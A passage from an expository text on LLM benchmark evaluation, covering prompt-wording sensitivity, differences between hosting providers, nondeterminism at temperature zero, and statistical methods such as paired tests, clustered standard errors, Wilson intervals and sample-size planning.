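Later studies did this at a much larger scale. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks with many paraphrased instructions, using 6.5 million instances, and found that the paraphrases changed the models' rankings as well as their scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) summarises this work alongside FormatSpread, a method that varies only separators, capital letters and spacing, and DOVE, a dataset that varies several parts of the prompt together. It also gives an extreme case from Cao and colleagues, in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best.

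Biderman and colleagues attribute the field's general neglect of uncertainty to the effort involved and to software defaults. Both also help explain why few researchers outside BigScience adopted the practice of testing with several prompt templates. Twelve templates on a 1,000-item benchmark take 12,000 queries instead of 1,000, and most evaluation programs print one score unless the user asks for more. Leaderboards and announcements also need a single number for each model. A developer whose model does well with the usual prompt has little reason to run more tests that may weaken that result.

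An evaluator can estimate the average score over templates with the compute of a single run by assigning each item one template at random. This gives much less information about the spread across templates, but running all the templates on a few hundred items would give a rough idea of it.

Researchers also have to choose which statistic of the distribution to report. The average suits someone who wants to know how the model does with ordinary prompts, and the maximum is closer to the goal of elicitation. Cao and colleagues argue for the minimum, as a lower bound on what a user can expect. If researchers don't state which one they report, readers can't compare their scores with those in other papers.

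### Whether current models still depend on wording

Two recent studies seem to disagree about how sensitive models are to changes in the prompt. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) finds that even leading models lose several points when someone alters a question without changing its meaning.

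Hua and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They first scored the answers in the traditional ways, by comparing the probabilities of the options on the multiple-choice tests and by extracting an answer with fixed rules on the others. They then had the models write their answers and gave them to a judge, along with the question and the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90% with the traditional scoring, a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge the standard deviation was 0.5. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. A range of 1.7 would fit.)

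They also measured how well the ranking of models under one template matched the ranking under another, using a correlation where 1 means the same order. For the four open models, switching from traditional scoring to the judge raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. The paper's overall figure of 0.90 for GPQA Diamond includes the three commercial models, which have no traditional scores, so the four-model figure gives a fairer comparison. On MATH, a set of competition problems, traditional scoring was already as stable as the judge because the program could recognise when two expressions were mathematically equal.

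For multiple-choice questions, this experiment lets the model write an answer, which the traditional method never does, and has a judge read it. The improvement could come from either change or both. In any case, the fault lies in the evaluation method, which supports the paper's main claim. The result also strengthens the case for publishing code, since a reader who has only the prompts can't tell which method produced the 25%.

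People checked the judge's grading on 50 questions per benchmark. One model had answered each of them under all 12 templates. It was either right every time or wrong every time on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. The average score can be stable while many individual answers change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

Romanou and colleagues at Meta measured those changes in individual answers. They altered questions from widely used benchmarks in four ways: by disturbing words with typos or wrong spacing, by padding the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, by adding irrelevant context such as a persona, and by paraphrasing. Their checks found that 99.8% of the altered questions they examined kept all the information needed to answer. For each model and type of change, the paper reports the largest drop from the original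 score, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. These are the drops for five of the eight models, in percentage points:

| Model | Disturbed words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

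The first column mostly concerns users, who make typing mistakes, since two laboratories running the same benchmark won't add different typos to it. Padding and paraphrase are closer to the ways evaluation programs differ. Padding lowered the scores of the two commercial models by less than two points and the score of the small Llama model by more than twenty. Paraphrasing barely affected any of these models except GPT-5, a result that agrees with what Hua and colleagues found. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by putting them into standard language.

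The drops are also somewhat inflated, because each comes from the worst result among several changes of the same type, and the lowest of several scores is partly low by chance. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about two points. When the model wrote out its reasoning at greater length, the average loss from three kinds of altered words shrank only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

Still, a single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. When several models have similar scores, small changes in those scores can reorder them. Padding with quotation marks or blank lines changed the order most. When the prompt had no worked examples, the correlation between the rankings before and after this padding was about 0.65.

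To separate hard questions from unstable ones, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the right-or-wrong results *Y* into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions' average scores + average variance within a question across wordings

Suppose a model answers four questions under four wordings each. It answers two correctly every time, one correctly twice and one incorrectly every time. Its average scores on the questions are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, which have a variance of 0.172. Only the score on the third question changes with the wording. Its variance is 0.25, or 0.0625 when averaged over all four questions. The total variance is 0.234, so the wording accounts for 27% of it. Romanou and colleagues found shares of around half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each version once, so these shares include any chance variation between runs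 and are upper limits for the effect of wording. The shares also don't measure how much the benchmark score changes, since changes on different questions can cancel out.

Newer models seem less sensitive to the layout of an ordinary multiple-choice prompt. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The difference was not statistically significant and also appeared between runs of the same set-up. In the older format experiment, Mixtral gained 25 points on ARC-Challenge when the prompt listed the options, while GPT-NeoX lost 46 points on ARC-Easy because it failed to follow the lettered format. Both results came from comparing answer probabilities, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for a current model that writes its own answers. They are still relevant to small models, models early in training and any evaluation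 that compares probabilities.

For agents, the choices that matter most are now in the scaffold, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, concludes that later models need fewer carefully chosen examples, but that phrasing, the required output format and the available tools can still affect their results. A scaffold is too large to print in a paper, so the commit hash is even more important.

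### The same weights from different companies

Many evaluators pay a company to run an open-weight model for them, and several companies may offer the same model under the same name. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists ways these services can differ, including limits on text length, added safety filters and quantization, which means storing the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. *Forty Questions* (2026) audited 104 services on OpenRouter, covering just 14 models. Prices for the same model differed by up to a factor of thirty, and some services didn't state the precision they used.

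Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies, changing nothing else and averaging four runs. Every model's score varied with the company, some more than others. Some services returned empty or unfinished answers, and some cut text off before the limit they advertised. When Epoch AI used gpt-oss through OpenRouter, Amazon's service did not receive the correct reasoning effort setting, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

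Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers after three retries, which it doesn't normally do in its published results. A careful evaluator would notice an error message and try again later, so part of the measured gap would disappear in practice. The reasoning fault is more serious because the answers still look normal. The problems were also worse for a recently released model than for an established one, which matters because evaluators usually want to test a model as soon as it comes out.

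The interface used to connect to a model can also change its score. Epoch AI cites a report from the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, through the company's own interface than through the standard one most programs use. MiniMax has a reason to make its own service look good, but the difference is large enough that evaluators should record which interface they used.

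Moonshot AI traced many complaints about its open models to users who had set the temperature and related settings incorrectly. It immediately locked the temperature at 1.0 on its own service when the model is reasoning. Subtler problems remained, so it compared its service with other companies' services. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports a large difference on one benchmark and similar differences across many providers.

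Some of the gaps between services may be due to chance. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services running gpt-oss-120B and found that the best and worst differed by 4.8 points on its combined quality score and by 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. If all 19 services were equally good and each measured score had a random error of 2.6 points, the expected gap between the best and the worst would be about 9.5 points. Unless each service answered the questions many times, the AIME gap is weak evidence of real differences in quality.

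*DiFR* (2025) describes a more sensitive test, which checks a service's output tokens against a reference copy of the model. Five public services running Llama 3.1 8B answered the same 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, and their agreement with the reference varied substantially. A poor match could come from heavy quantization, which may make answers worse, or from a harmless difference in the chat template. An evaluator can use such a test to detect that two services differ, but must run the benchmark to learn which scores higher.

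### Different answers at temperature zero

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which removes the random draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that Qwen3-235B, a large open model, gave 80 different answers when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

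The cause starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token it produces.

The order of addition can change with the number of other users. A server processes requests in batches to make full use of its chips, and the size of a batch depends on how many people are using the service. When the batch is large, the software can give each long sum to a single processing unit. A small batch would leave some units idle, so the software may split each sum into pieces and combine them at the end. This changes the order of addition, so the total differs very slightly.

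Usually this makes no difference, since one token is much more probable than the rest. It matters when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two runs chose different words, and since each token depends on the ones before it, the rest of the text can diverge too.

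Many engineers, like Yuan and colleagues, instead attributed the problem to the chip's parallel units finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab points out that repeating the same matrix multiplication on a chip 1,000 times gives identical results, and that the standard calculations for generating text don't depend on which unit finishes first. The batch size varies from one request to the next, and the user can neither see nor control it.

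This affects benchmark scores more when the answers are long and the questions are few. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. They used BF16, a common 16-bit number format. The scores of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9 points on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 but only 1 point on the 500 questions of MATH500. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, the standard deviation on AIME was below 2 points. With the 32-bit format FP32, the AIME variation disappeared for all four models.

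Other tests also show that the number format matters. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran small models on the same hardware in two 16-bit formats, and between 49% and 100% of the prompts produced different text. An earlier study by Atil and colleagues, cited in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), found double-digit swings in accuracy between repeated runs at temperature zero. However, the text changes much more often than the score, because two differently worded solutions often reach the same answer. Epoch AI describes the effect of splitting a model across chips in different ways as measurable but small.

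Engineers can remove the batch effect by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of the fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode now available in SGLang, another program for running models. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that splitting the model over a different number of chips can still change the output, so a laboratory with four chips may be unable to reproduce the exact text from one with eight.

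Calculating in FP32 also helps, but Yuan and colleagues say it doubles the memory and time a model needs. They recommend it for evaluators who can do only one run at temperature zero. Otherwise they advise running the benchmark several times at a higher temperature and reporting the average with error bars. With 16 tries per AIME question, the DeepSeek model's average in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across set-ups, and with 64 tries it fell to 0.4. Evaluators who reach a model through an API can't change its number format or control the batches, so of these options they can usually only repeat the run. Repeating the run is also the better choice for most benchmark comparisons, because software that gives the same answer 1,000 times still shows only one of the answers the model might have given.

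## The statistics of a benchmark score

Suppose a benchmark has 164 items, as HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, does. Model A answers 139 correctly and model B answers 131, so they score 84.8% and 79.9%, and A leads by 4.9 percentage points. Someone choosing between the models wants to know whether A is better or was lucky with these particular items.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) collects the formulas for answering this question. Most are standard in other sciences, but few papers on language models used them. Other statisticians have since disputed how well the formulas work on small benchmarks, and every formula depends on an assumption about where the benchmark items came from.

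### The standard error and the 95% interval

Miller treats the items as a random draw from a very large, imaginary population of similar questions. The evaluator wants to know μ, the average score the model would get over that population, but sees only the scores s₁, …, sₙ on n items. Their average, s̄, is the estimate of μ.

The standard error measures how far s̄ typically falls from μ. If the items are independent, the variance of the sum of their scores is n times the variance of one score. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves

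Var(s̄) = n Var(s) / n² = Var(s) / n

SE = √(Var(s) / n)

The evaluator estimates Var(s) from the observed scores. When every score is 0 or 1, there is a shortcut. Such a score equals its own square, so its variance (the average of the squares minus the square of the average) is μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ). Putting s̄ in place of μ gives

SE = √(s̄(1 − s̄) / n)

For model A this is √(0.848 × 0.152 / 164), or 2.8 points, and for model B it is 3.1 points. The shortcut works only for right-or-wrong scores. Miller points out that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models also used it for scores that give partial credit, which made those intervals too wide.

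By the Central Limit Theorem, the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore s̄ ± 1.96 SE, which runs from 79.3% to 90.3% for A and from 73.7% to 86.0% for B. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, an evaluator needs four times as many items to halve the interval's width.

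### Comparing two models on the same items

The two intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle whether A is better, because the evaluator needs the standard error of the difference. If the two scores came from separate sets of items, their variances would add:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(2.8² + 3.1²) ≈ 4.2 points

Dividing the difference by its standard error gives z = 4.9 / 4.2 ≈ 1.16. By convention, a difference is statistically significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5% of the time when two models are equally good. A z of 1.16 is not significant, because equally good models would show a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

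This is the best an outsider can do with two published totals. But A and B answered the same 164 items, and the item-level results contain more information:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 125 | 14 |
| A wrong | 6 | 19 |

A paired comparison subtracts B's score from A's on each item, which gives 1 for 14 items, −1 for 6 and 0 for the other 144. The evaluator then treats these differences as a single list of scores. Their average is 8/164, the same 4.9 points. Their variance is 20/164 − (8/164)² ≈ 0.120, so the standard error is √(0.120 / 164), or 2.7 points, and z rises to about 1.81. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.4 to +10.2 points.

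The standard error shrinks because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. In symbols,

Var(s̄_A − s̄_B) = (Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)) / n

The covariance is positive when both models tend to score high on the same items and low on the same items. Here the correlation between their item scores is 0.59. Pairing needs no extra data, so Miller recommends it wherever both models answered the same items. Researchers who can't release item-level results could at least report the correlation, since readers can calculate the paired standard error from it and the two models' separate standard errors.

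A z of 1.81 corresponds to p ≈ 0.07, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large between equally good models. That figure relies on a bell-curve approximation. An exact sign test avoids the approximation and uses only the 20 items where the models differ. If the models were equally good, each of those items would be like a coin toss. The probability of 14 or more heads in 20 tosses is 0.058. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in B's favour gives p ≈ 0.12.

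Many statisticians consider the exact test too cautious, because with only 20 tosses its p-value moves in large jumps. A compromise called the mid-p test counts only half the probability of the observed split, and gives 0.078 here. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends it for comparing two models on 15 to 100 right-or-wrong items. None of the three p-values is below 0.05. The data favour A, but they are compatible with a tie as well as with a lead of ten points.

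### Items that come in groups

DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong together, so the scores aren't independent and their variances no longer simply add. The variance of a sum also includes the covariance of every pair of scores. Miller assumes that different passages are independent, which leaves only the pairs within a passage, or cluster:

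SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄)

Here s_{i,c} is the score on item i of cluster c. The product is positive when two items from one cluster both score above average or both score below it. If the scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error. If the items in a cluster always get the same score, each cluster counts as a single item.

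Miller computed both versions for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Source of the grouping | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One maths question in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

A ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,030 unrelated ones. RACE-H also asks several questions about each passage, but its ratio is low, so evaluators can't guess the correction from the format.

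If every cluster has m items and the average correlation between two items in a cluster is ρ, the ordinary standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Survey statisticians call the quantity under the root the design effect. If the 164 items formed 41 clusters of four with ρ = 0.5, the factor would be √2.5, and A's standard error would rise from 2.8 to 4.4 points. To compare two models, the evaluator applies the clustered formula to the paired differences.

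Repeated trials of one prompt also form a cluster. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) used many trials of each set-up to test how models reason in strategic games. Its intervals became a median of 4.1 times wider when the researchers resampled whole set-ups instead of treating every trial as independent.

### Several answers to each item

A model may answer the same item differently on different tries. Miller writes the score on item i as xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the model's average over endless tries and εᵢ is the chance part of a single try. The variance of the benchmark score then has two parts:

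Var(s̄) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Var(x) is data noise, the variation that comes from which items the benchmark happens to contain. E[σ²] is prediction noise, the variance between tries on one item, averaged over the items. If the evaluator collects K answers per item and averages them, only the prediction noise shrinks:

Var(s̄) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Miller's example assumes that the items range evenly from impossible (x = 0) to certain (x = 1), so Var(x) is 1/12. An item with success rate x has a prediction noise of x(1 − x), which averages 1/6 over the items. With one answer per item, the total variance is 1/4. Two answers per item reduce it by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers brings it below 1/12. To reduce the score's variance further, the evaluator needs more items.

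Repeated runs may help less with real models. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. On average, a model's five attempts all passed or all failed on 80% of the problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by only 14%.

With five answers to each of 164 items, the evaluator must average the scores for each item before computing the standard error, because the benchmark still has only 164 items. Treating the answers as 820 independent results would wrongly cut A's standard error from 2.8 to 1.3 points.

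When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, the evaluator can use the probability of the correct token as the score, which removes prediction noise without sampling repeated answers. This isn't possible when a company hides the probabilities or the model writes out its reasoning first.

Setting the temperature to zero also makes the answers more consistent, but Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. If a model gets a true-or-false item right 60% of the time at temperature 1, it scores 100% on that item at temperature zero, because it always takes the more probable answer. An item with a 40% success rate drops to zero. Scores move to the extremes, and in Miller's example data noise triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

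The total variance of a single answer's score is 1/4 at either temperature. On any right-or-wrong benchmark, whatever the mix of data noise and prediction noise, the variance of one score is μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average score. Lowering the temperature can therefore reduce the total only by changing the average score. It also takes away the evaluator's chance to reduce the noise by repeating questions, because the model mostly gives the same answer again.

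Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score. If success rates range evenly from one third to 1, the average score is 67% at temperature 1. At temperature zero, the model correctly answers every item with a success rate above one half. These items make up three quarters of the benchmark, so it scores 75%. That score is the right one only for someone who plans to use the model at temperature zero.

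### How many items an evaluation needs

An evaluator can work out before running anything whether a benchmark is large enough to detect a given difference. Let δ be the smallest true difference worth detecting. The observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. It varies around δ, and it will exceed that threshold 80% of the time if δ lies a further 0.84 standard errors above it. So δ must equal about 2.80 standard errors. Writing out the paired standard error and solving for n gives

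n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

where ω² is the variance of the true item-by-item differences between the models, σ_A² and σ_B² are their prediction noise, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per item.

Miller considers a case where δ = 0.03, a difference of 3 points. Both models' scores are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, their correlation is 0.5, and the evaluator uses token probabilities, so there is no prediction noise. Then ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/9, and n is about 969. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 items.

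The required number of items depends on these assumptions. If each model instead writes one answer per item, prediction noise adds 1/6 to the variance for each model, and the requirement rises to about 3,900 items. With ten answers per item, it falls to about 1,260.

The inputs are simpler to choose when each item has one right-or-wrong answer, because the bracket in the formula is then close to the share of items on which the models disagree. An evaluator can estimate this share from any earlier pair of similar models. In the worked example, A and B disagree on 12% of items, so detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,040 items. If they disagreed on 30%, it would take about 2,600.

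The formula can also be solved for the smallest difference an evaluator can expect to detect 80% of the time. With 164 items and this rate of disagreement, that difference is 7.6 points. If A's true lead is 4.9 points, a benchmark of this size had only about a 44% chance of producing a significant result. The lack of one is therefore weak evidence that the models are equal.

### Small benchmarks

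The intervals above rely on the Central Limit Theorem, which holds only approximately when n is small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, agree that evaluations should have error bars but argue against using this theorem to compute them for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. Many newer benchmarks are that small, because expert-written items are expensive. MLE-bench has 75 machine learning competitions, and a single AIME contest has 15 problems. FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories have fewer than three problems.

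The failure is clearest at a score of 100%, where the standard error is √(1 × 0 / n) = 0 and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even if the benchmark has only 20 items. Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals in real results from a 20-item test of tool use and a 15-item AIME contest. They also found intervals that extended past 100%.

A model that is right on 98% of all such items will get a perfect score on 20 of them about two thirds of the time. The 95% interval misses the true value every time this happens, so it fails at least two thirds of the time instead of the intended 5%.

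To measure the problem more generally, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 items, the usual 95% interval missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and it did worse on smaller benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. When items were grouped, even intervals based on the clustered standard error missed too often.

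Better methods exist for right-or-wrong scores. The Wilson interval keeps every possible true accuracy θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, but computes the standard error from θ instead of from the score. Solving for θ gives

(s̄ + z²/2n ± z √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The width no longer falls to zero at a perfect score, because values of θ just below 100% have a nonzero standard error.

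The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval replaces the bell curve with exact probabilities for the number of correct answers. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which the observed score or a higher one would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which the observed score or a lower one would occur 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time for any number of questions, but it is usually wider than necessary.

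A Bayesian interval starts from a distribution of plausible accuracies, called a prior, and updates it with the data. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, then after k correct answers out of n the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), which most statistical software can compute. The interval covers the middle 95% of this distribution. An evaluator can use the same method to compute the probability that one model is better than another, which a confidence interval doesn't provide.

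| Method | 20 right out of 20 | 164 right out of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 83.9% to 100% | 97.7% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 83.2% to 100% | 97.8% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 83.9% to 99.9% | 97.8% to 99.98% |

For model A's score of 139 out of 164, the Wilson interval is 78.5% to 89.5%, compared with 79.3% to 90.3% from the usual formula. The choice of method makes little difference for a score in the eighties on a benchmark of this size, but a large one when there are only 20 items or the score is nearly perfect.

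The simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian intervals, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that those intervals assume. In versions where the two distributions differed, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones. The evidence for the Wilson interval is stronger, because it also did well without assuming any such distribution.

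Later simulations support the Wilson interval but not every Bayesian recommendation. Arawjo tested intervals on sets of 15 to 100 items, using fixed pass rates from 2% to 98% and small samples of real benchmark results. The Wilson interval again performed well for single scores, while bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly all conditions. For paired right-or-wrong data, an interval published by Bonett and Price in 2012 had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method from Bowyer and colleagues and ran much faster. Bonett and Price's interval adds one imaginary item to each kind of disagreement before applying the paired formula. In the worked example, it runs from −0.7 to +10.3 points, slightly wider than the usual paired interval.

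Bowyer and colleagues decline to say how large a benchmark must be for the usual formula to be safe. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large benchmarks. Their argument is convincing for a single right-or-wrong score, since the Wilson interval takes one line of code. It is less convincing for grouped items, where their Bayesian method needs an explicit model of how accuracy varies between groups.

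### Software and comparisons among many models

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a Python library that computes most of these quantities from a table of item-level scores. It can load outputs saved by the Harness or HELM. It offers Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, resampling by cluster, sample-size calculations and several paired tests. When two models disagree on fewer than 25 items, its McNemar test is the exact sign test, so it would give a p-value of 0.12 for A and B. For the paired difference it uses a bootstrap interval, which Arawjo's simulations suggest is too narrow on small benchmarks. Arawjo's package, evalstats, chooses a method based on the number of items and the type of score, and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

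Both packages also correct for multiple comparisons. Nine models make 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 1.8 false findings on average. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next smallest by 35 and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, it is raised to match.

Chandrahas applied this correction to the MMLU scores of nine models in the Llama 3 report. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. All three had z above 2, so they would have passed an uncorrected test. The report gave only total scores, so Chandrahas had to use unpaired tests. A paired test on item-level outputs might well have found some of these three gaps significant.

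### What the items are a sample of

Benchmark creators rarely draw items at random from a defined population. They write the items, collect them from exams or keep those that are difficult for current models. Zhou and colleagues used the 100 most recent free problems from the programming site LeetCode, and acknowledged that treating these as a random sample is an idealisation.

If the items are not a random sample, the usual interval reflects only how the score might vary across other sets of items produced by the same process, and only if that process behaves like a random draw. It doesn't account for the difference between those items and the ones a user cares about, however large the benchmark is.

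Sometimes the fixed set of items is itself the target. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the companion report AI 800-3, separates benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, meaning performance on the broader population of similar items. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, explains why the uncertainty differs. Anyone who repeats the evaluation will use the same items, so differences in difficulty between them are not sampling noise. Only prediction noise remains:

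SE_fixed = √(E[σ²] / (nK))

Ye describes an extreme case in which a model always solves the same half of a benchmark's problems and never solves the rest. Every run scores exactly 50%, so there is no uncertainty about the model's score on that fixed set. With 164 problems, the usual formula would still give a standard error of 3.9 percentage points.

An evaluator can't calculate SE_fixed from one run, because a single answer to each item doesn't show whether the model would answer differently next time. Suppose model A gets the same total on two runs of the test, but its result changes on 10 of the 164 items. The estimated prediction noise is 0.5 for each of those items and zero for the others, so E[σ²] is 5/164, or about 0.03. For the average of the two runs, SE_fixed is 1.0 point, while the standard error for new items of the same kind is about 2.6 points.

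When a laboratory reruns a published benchmark with the same model and items, its score should differ from the published one only through prediction noise. In this example, the standard error of the difference between two single runs is about 1.9 points, so a gap of more than 4 points suggests that something in the set-up differs. A laboratory that used the standard error for new items might dismiss a gap of 7 points as chance and never look for the cause.

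Treating every answer from repeated runs as independent gives the wrong interval both for new problems and for the fixed set. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, the interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

In some applications the whole population is available. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) gives advice on testing models that sort research abstracts for a literature review. Once a model has classified every abstract in a review, the results for that review have no sampling error, and anyone who reports an interval should say which wider population it refers to. But an interval is necessary if researchers test the model on a random subset of the abstracts to decide whether to trust it with the rest.

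Drawing a random subset from a known benchmark falls between the two cases. If the target is the score on the full set, the usual standard error is multiplied by √(1 − n/N), where n is the size of the subset and N the size of the full set, because fewer questions are left unscored as n approaches N. OLMES samples 1,000 of the 2,376 ARC-Easy questions, which makes the standard error about 24% smaller than the usual formula gives.

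NIST also proposes estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each item's difficulty and each language model's ability. In NIST's tests of 22 language models, this gave similar scores with narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions about the data. Two language models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not in generalized accuracy, so evaluators should state which they are reporting.

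### Planning the number of sources

When related items add little new information, an evaluator has to choose how many sources to use as well as how many items. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checks whether the design effect can predict the loss of precision before an evaluation is run. The formulas are old, but Qiu tested them on real results that were not used in the prediction.

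One test used GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of each school maths problem by changing the details in a template. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer the problems, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 from different numbers of templates:

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score, in points | Usual 95% intervals that contained the target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% |
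| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% |

The usual interval stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, because its formula depends on the number of problems, not on the number of templates. With ten templates, the interval contained the true score only about half the time. Adding problems to the same templates hardly helps. With 20 templates, going from five problems each to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

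Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from a pilot on 15 other questions. For ten problems per template, the simple design effect predicts an increase by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.8. The measured increase over the 100-template design was larger, a factor of 3.52, because that design used a large share of the available templates and was therefore unusually precise. When Qiu accounted for the limited supply of templates, the predicted factor rose to 3.49.

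The other main test used SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 software projects. Tasks from the same project had much less in common, with ρ around 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much precision as 26 chosen at random. Published item-level results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical loss of precision for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. The loss for an individual system could be noticeably larger or smaller.

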